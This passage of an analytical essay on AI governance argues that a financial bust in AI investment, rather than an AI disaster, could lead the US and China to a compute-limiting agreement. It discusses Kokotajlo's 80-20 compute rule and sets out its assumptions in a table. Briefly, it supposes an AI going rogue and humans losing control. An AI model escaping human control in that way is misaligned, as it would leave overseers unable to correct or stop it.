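Even agreements with stronger motives look fragile. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. In their analysis, the agreement would have a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that they can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. The objection would apply more strongly to a story that also assumed a financial crisis.

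And a bust may reduce the fear that any useful agreement depends on, as it does in the Plateau.

### The case that it is a blind spot

Published scenarios mostly assume either that AI works and money is plentiful, or that AI disappoints and money runs out. They leave out the case where AI keeps getting more powerful while its investors lose their money. Citrini Research comes closest, but in its scenario AI spending continues through the crash.

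Such a bust could happen, as it did in telecoms, if cheap competitors take the profits or if companies build faster than customers can find uses for the models. It needn't remove the motive for an agreement, because officials would still have dangerous AI to worry about and would have less money to spend on the race.

The historical treaties also had more than one cause. Fear and expense both motivated the Washington negotiations in 1921, and Gorbachev worried about both nuclear war and his budget. In Gan's model, a modest rise in the cost of racing makes a pause easier to keep, as long as it affects both sides. A scenario could therefore include cost pressure without making it the main catalyst, but none of those in the table does so.

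Cost is also worth considering because it might lead rivals to negotiate sooner than a disaster would. Kokotajlo's wargames suggest that governments will often act too late if it takes a disaster to make them act, whereas lenders might lose patience before any AI goes rogue. An agreement made then would probably have weaker safety terms, but it may still be more useful than a strict one made after control is lost.

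A shortage of money would also solve one of Plan A's harder problems. Kokotajlo worries that compute would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so that if the deal failed, the race would restart much faster. So he wants rivals to hold kill switches for each other's new chips, or to build their new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If builders on both sides had run out of money, there would be far less new compute to destroy.

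Alexander quotes the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plan ready shapes what follows. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A for a crisis caused by AI's abilities. A financial crisis could come first, and a plan for it would need different terms.

### A scenario in which cost brings a deal

Suppose interest rates stay high through 2027 and two heavily indebted data-centre companies default. Bondholders then refuse to lend more to the hyperscalers. AI models are still improving and customers are still paying for them, but the revenue doesn't cover new construction. The US government decides it can't let the leading developers fail, and by 2028 it is spending $300 billion a year to support them. That is nearly a third of the defence budget, and the treasury secretary has to find the money.

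Beijing sees that a state programme has replaced the commercial boom and feels it must match that programme, even though the slump has cut Chinese exports and private investors are little help. Carnegie Endowment (2025) already described China's venture capital as "dry" in September 2025. Each American advance appears in Chinese models within a year. An AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals in both countries keeps officials frightened.

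In 2029 a new American president, who campaigned against data centres, proposes a three-year agreement. Neither country will build new AI sites above one gigawatt, and developers will use at least 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at most 20 per cent for research and training. Inspectors will check both limits. Kokotajlo has suggested the 80–20 split as an American rule because he thinks a government could easily enforce it. He estimates that developers now use about half their compute for research and training.

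The split would save money because research compute brings in no immediate revenue. A developer that spends $60 billion a year on compute, half of it on research, could keep serving the same customers for $30 billion. The split would limit its research compute to $7.5 billion, so its total bill would fall to $37.5 billion. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting research compute by three-quarters would slow research by a little under half. Kokotajlo guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

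The negotiators would also have less to settle than in Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that the plan has no procedure for governments to decide what to permit. A fixed cap on new sites and research needs fewer such decisions, much as the Washington treaty limited tonnage without regulating tactics.

The story depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
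|---|---|---|
| Lenders withdraw while AI keeps improving | Telecoms builders failed while traffic grew | Investors were still buying AI bonds in autumn 2026 |
| Washington takes over part of the bill | It fears losing to China | Both left and right oppose a bailout |
| Beijing comes under strain at the same time | Private capital is scarce and the slump cuts exports | It controls the largest banks, and AI is a small part of its budget |
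| Extra spending seems to buy no lasting lead | Chinese developers copy American advances quickly | Leaders may think the first superintelligence will decide everything |
| Both governments still fear AI | Cyberattacks would continue after a crash | A crash would discredit people who gave warnings |
| The limits save money and inspectors can check them | Research earns nothing at first, and large sites are visible | Companies still owe rent, and research can be disguised as customer work |
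| An American president is willing to propose it | Voters dislike data centres | Few likely candidates had backed even a domestic pause by August 2026 |

The third assumption is the weakest. If it is false, China has little reason to sign, and the United States either continues its support programme or cuts back unilaterally.

If the seven assumptions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of holding, all seven would hold less than 1 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent each, the figure would be about 8 per cent. The assumptions aren't independent, since a severe world slump would make the first three more likely together and could make the fifth less likely. The calculation only illustrates how quickly a plausible story becomes improbable as it relies on more assumptions, and the same arithmetic applies to Plan A.

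The risk of a renewed race would be greatest in 2032, when the agreement expired. Credit might have recovered by then, and better algorithms would have made research much cheaper. Both governments could afford to start racing again, and might do so unless they had used the three years to find another reason for restraint.
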